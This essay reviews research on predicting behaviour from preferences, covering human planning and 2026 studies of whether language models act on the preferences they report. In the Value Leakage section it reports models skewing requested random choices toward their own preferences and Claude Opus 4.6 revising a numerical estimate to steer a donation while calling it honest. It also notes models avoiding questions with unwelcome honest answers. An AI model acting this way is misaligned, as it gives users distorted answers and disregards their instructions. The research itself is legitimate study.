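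This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If we can decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing what someone did, we can explain almost any failure to plan as a sensible way to avoid effort. To prevent this, we could estimate the effort from one set of problems and use it to predict how far the same person looks ahead in another. If they don't look further ahead when planning helps more, or less far when it helps less, they aren't adjusting their planning in the way the theory describes.

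### New rewards and new routes

People in the pruning experiment worked with a fixed map. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) studied how people adjust when either the rewards or the transitions between states change. In two behavioral studies, people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test of this kind. People first see two sequences of three pictures, one followed by, say, $10 and the other by $1. They then see both sequences again, starting from the second picture. In one version of the test, the rewards have been swapped. In the other, the final pictures have swapped places, but each is still followed by the same reward. Finally, people choose between the two opening pictures, which they haven't seen since the first phase.

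The second opening picture now leads to $10 in both versions, so anyone who works out the consequences afresh should switch to it. People who rely on something they stored earlier may not:

| What the person relies on | After the rewards swap | After the routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| The current map and rewards | Switches | Switches |
| A stored value for each opening picture | Doesn't switch | Doesn't switch |
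| A stored prediction of which pictures follow | Switches | Doesn't switch |

The last row describes the successor representation. For every state s, the person stores M(s, s′), the number of future visits to expect to each state s′, with later visits discounted. The value of s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summing over all states s′

where R(s′) is the reward in s′. If R changes, a person can update V at once by using the new rewards in the same sum. If the routes change, M is out of date for the opening pictures until the person has gone through the sequences from the start again. Ignoring discounting, after the routes swap the stored prediction still connects the first opening picture to the final picture worth $10, so the person still chooses it.

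People always want more money, so the comparison separates their knowledge of the map from their ranking of outcomes. It also rules out that they rely only on a stored value for each opening picture, because they would then be equally inflexible in both versions. But it doesn't show that people rely only on stored predictions. Someone who sometimes plans and sometimes uses stored predictions would still adjust better to new rewards than to new routes on average. A planner who learned the new routes less well than the new rewards could also produce this difference. We could test that explanation by asking people to state the new routes just before they choose.

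Stored predictions also complicate other tests of planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that they can produce choices that look like the result of a fresh search through the map. Someone who quickly switches to a destination with a larger reward may not have planned at all. Closing a road on the way there is a more demanding test, and a forecaster should allow for the possibility that people will set off towards the closed road even when they know it is closed.

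## Whether language models act on the preferences they report

Language models, the programs that write text in reply to a prompt, are in some ways easier to study than people. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, start each one afresh, and change a single phrase to see what difference it makes. Many models also answer fairly consistently when asked which of two outcomes they prefer. According to studies published in 2026, a forecaster can use these answers to predict some kinds of behavior in other situations, but not others. A "preference" here is only a tendency to choose one thing over another, and none of the studies depends on whether models feel anything.

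### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of described outcomes. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that each outcome has a fixed utility. In each comparison, the agent acts as if it added a random error to both utilities and picked the outcome with the higher total. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is

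P(i over j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / s)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose B, A and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and s is 1. The agent then picks A over B 84% of the time and C over A 98% of the time. To fit the model, a program searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most likely.

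The gaps between these utilities show how reliably the agent picks one outcome over another. They don't show which gambles it would accept, because nobody has asked it about gambles. An agent with these fitted utilities might refuse to swap A for an even chance of B or C.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied this method to seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. In three of the four domains, the outcomes were numbers of people or animals saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. The fourth domain consisted of political proposals. The researchers fitted a separate ranking for each model and domain, and held back 5% of the pairs for testing. The 28 rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%.

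Some of these predictions were easy, because the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. But the rankings also predicted 92.1% of the choices about political proposals, which had no such numbers. This is good evidence that a model's answers to such questions follow a stable pattern.

### One ordering or several

The Thurstonian model treats every inconsistency as random error around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight language models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in four wordings and in both orders.

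If a single ranking with equally large, independent errors explains the choices, their frequencies must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks C over A 80% of the time and A over B 70% of the time. It must then pick C over B at least 80% of the time, because the utility gap between C and B is larger than either of the other gaps. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

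Some violations could arise because a model is less sure about some items than others, which the test doesn't allow for. But independent errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a utility can't produce a loop like this one, even if the errors are larger for some items than for others.

A mixture of rankings can. Suppose an agent uses one of three rankings at random each time it answers:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
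|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | A | B |
| Second | A | B | C |
| Third | B | C | A |

If each ranking is equally likely, the agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its most common choices therefore form a loop, even though no single ranking contains one.

Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five rankings, each with its own probability of producing an answer and its own rate of random choices. In most cases this model predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and the cities.

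These rankings may not be different sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most, which looks like a persistent confusion about the city. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist.

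An average ranking may predict the model's most common choice well but predict individual replies poorly, which is a problem for forecasters because a user gets only one reply at a time. The number of rankings needed to describe a model's choices also seems to depend on the subject. Gemma 4 31B's choices required only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

### Working for a preferred outcome

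A model might consistently choose one outcome over another but do nothing to bring it about. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman told models they were entering a contest and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if judges picked their entry. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese.

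A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered. Each judge saw them in both orders, and the majority decided. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in ties. The table leaves these out and shows how often the first condition in each row won.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
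| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% | 48.6% |
| Request for effort against no request | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

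The models did no better when they were working for an outcome they ranked highly, with no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A direct request for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to notice. The request made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer, while a high-ranked outcome added 0.3 and 1.6 words.

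A small effect is possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the average win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably raise the win rate, though the 10% of pairs with the largest differences had the highest rate, at 57.3%. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either. The models also didn't write better essays for a chance to save 1,000 people than for a contest with no stated outcome.

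The last row of the table shows that a stated outcome can affect the quality of the entries. When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse entries, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. But the researchers chose the harmful causes themselves, expecting that developers had trained the models to avoid them, so the result doesn't show that the models were following their own rankings.

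Slama and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar split in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

### Preferences that affect answers

In some experiments, models seem to act on their preferences even when the user has asked them not to. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to score 100 weekend activities in and around Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends who couldn't agree asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random.

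GPT-5.5 usually picked the activity it had scored higher. Across the 100 activities, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. The researchers then gave the model a tool that showed the current time to six decimal places, which it could have used to choose randomly. The correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits would mean after seeing them. With a coin-flip tool, for which the obvious rule is heads for the first option and tails for the second, the correlation fell to 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

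GPT-5.5 may have been trying to spare the friends a bad weekend rather than pursuing its own preferences. Betley and colleagues also asked the models how good each activity would be for the user, and GPT-5.5's answers predicted its picks almost as well as its earlier scores did, with a correlation of 0.80. Either way, the earlier scores predicted its behavior well in a situation where they should have made no difference.

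In another experiment, the model has to act to get the outcome it prefers. A user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of how many spots all living giraffes have and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In a second version, the good cause gets the money if the estimate is below the threshold. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions, favoring the good cause. In one case, the estimate had to be below 40 million for the good cause to benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then revised its figures several times until it reached 36 million, repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

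Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. This conflicts with the writing contest results, but an exploratory finding is weaker evidence than Zhou and Ackerman's large controlled comparison.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most studies of models' preferences end when the model answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had picked. These choices are revealed preferences because the model has to do the task it chooses.

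One experiment tested whether models avoid tedious work. Models chose between doing a task with some number of items and doing it with twice as many. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. A model that picks the shorter version may just prefer to write less, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that required similar amounts of text. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

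In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers wrote others to match what models produce when they can write about anything, mostly contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. Nearly every model preferred this group of questions to any other. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user might not want to hear. The fitted scores imply that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

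The third experiment used tasks from real occupations. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate, though they agreed with each other less than they had about the questions. Wang and colleagues stopped each reply after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, so the models only began these tasks, though they didn't know this would happen when they chose.

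More capable models had fewer loops in their choices between questions. The occupational tasks showed no clear trend once the researchers left out models that strongly favored options in a particular position.

These results help predict which task a model will choose. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it does a preferred task better. The results also concern the simplest way of acting on a preference, which is to pick the preferred option. In the writing contest, by contrast, the model had to do one thing well to get another.

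### Several motives in one decision

Models often face decisions in which things they might care about conflict. Abels and colleagues studied such decisions in three economic games, played by Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Games lasted one to five rounds. In each round, the model and a scripted partner each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the model knew the rule the partner followed.

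- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution is too small.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, both draw on a stock that regrows, but that collapses if they take too much.

The players' choices also affect an environmental score that is worth no money to either of them. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the utility function is

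U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_aY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_envE

Here X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's, and E is the environmental score. The weight θ_m is for money, θ_eq for avoiding inequality and θ_env for the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The altruism weight θ_a divides θ_m between the two players' money. At 0, all of θ_m goes to the model's own money, and at 0.5 it is split equally.

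The second part of the model describes how preferences lead to choices. It includes the discount factor and the probability of looking only one step ahead, which we met earlier. The probability of action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(a) + ωp_one(a)] + ε/11

With probability ε, the model picks one of the 11 actions at random. Otherwise, it considers only the next step with probability ω, and all the remaining rounds with probability 1 − ω. Either way, it is more likely to choose actions with higher scores, but isn't certain to choose the best one. The model may also tend to repeat its last action. Abels and colleagues estimate the preferences and these other features together, because a low contribution could come from selfishness or from poor planning. They don't claim to have found the only way to separate the two.

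The same language models also took 15 choice tests, which included standard economic tests where a model might divide money with someone else or give some of it to an environmental cause. All three models valued the other person's money about as much as their own in the tests, but their altruism was close to zero in the games. They also gave the environment less weight in the games.

Suppose that each token the model contributes in the public goods game returns 0.5 tokens to it and gives its partner 0.8, so the model loses 0.5 tokens for each one it contributes. If it cares only about money, it gains utility by contributing when 0.8θ_a > 0.5(1 − θ_a), or θ_a > 0.38. A forecaster would predict that the model contributes everything if they relied on the tests, but nothing if they relied on its play in the games.

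The models showed the same kind of mismatch when they played the games. In every game, all three earned more for themselves in the final round than their test answers implied.

In a further experiment, the models were told to adopt particular priorities and mostly did so, but more closely in some games than in others. When they were told to care only about the environment, their estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool resource dilemma.

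Preferences estimated in one game were a better guide to preferences in another game than those estimated from the tests. This was clearest for the weights on money and the environment and usually true for inequality, but there was little difference for altruism. The comparison is between estimated weights, so it doesn't directly show which source predicts more choices. The games also resemble each other more than they resemble the tests, which may account for some of the advantage.

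Abels and colleagues estimated models' preferences and planning habits in one game and used them, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. In most cases, this predicted the chosen action at least as well as assuming that the model followed its instructions and planned perfectly. This is useful to a forecaster who can watch a model but doesn't know its instructions. However, all the partners followed fixed rules that the models knew, and the researchers described each game in only one way. Predictions might be worse with unfamiliar partners or different wording.

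### Why reported preferences fail to predict effort

Limited planning doesn't seem to be the main reason for these gaps. The models acted more selfishly than the tests implied even in the final round of a game, when there was nothing left to plan. In the writing contest, a model only had to understand that better work was more likely to win and that winning would bring about the outcome. Letting it reason first didn't help.

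Sensitivity to the prompt is a better explanation for the results in the games. A model asked about the environment may answer as someone who cares about it, but the same model may play to win when given a game with tokens and a partner. If so, a forecaster should estimate preferences in situations similar to the one being predicted. But prompt sensitivity doesn't fully explain the writing contest, where the prompt stated the outcome just before the task. It doesn't explain why stating the outcome made no difference when asking for effort did.

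Another possibility is that the contest was a poor test of motivation. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by d and costs the agent e in utility. It then makes the effort only if

d × [u(outcome) − u(nothing)] > e

If the two outcomes are worth 1 and 3 more than nothing, and d is 0.1, the effort is worth 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The agent works harder for the second only if e is between 0.1 and 0.3. If e is below 0.1, it does its best for both, and if e is above 0.3, it does its best for neither. An agent could therefore strongly prefer one outcome and still produce work of equal quality for both.

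The first of these cases doesn't fit the results, because the models improved when prompted to, so they weren't already doing their best. This also suggests that they aren't very averse to effort, unless they put a high value on following instructions. It is harder to rule out that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, in which case d would be zero. The harmful outcomes did affect their work, so they didn't treat the whole story as irrelevant. But training may have made them reluctant to help with anything harmful, whether or not they think it is real.

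Having several rankings could also weaken the effect of an incentive, because an outcome that ranks high on average might rank low in the ranking a model uses while it writes. This seems unlikely to remove the effect completely, because a single ranking predicted 94.4% of the models' choices. If the models do have several rankings, these must mostly agree about the outcomes in the contest.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings don't act as incentives. This seems the best explanation for their own results, although the cost kept them from testing the most advanced models. But their conclusion would be too strong as a claim about everything models do. In the giraffe experiment, models changed their estimates to direct money to a good cause, so they can treat one thing as a means to another.

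Two differences between the experiments might explain this. The giraffe prompt labeled one cause good and the other bad, whereas most of the low-ranked outcomes in the contest were still mildly good, such as saving one jellyfish. Also, the model could determine where the money went by changing a single number, while a better essay only improved its chances of winning the contest. To find out which difference matters, researchers could repeat the giraffe experiment with outcomes from the top and bottom of each model's own ranking, without calling either one good or bad. If the estimates still shifted towards the higher-ranked outcome, that would show that a model can act on its ranking when it has a simple and certain way to get what it prefers. If they didn't, the models in the original experiment were probably responding to the labels.
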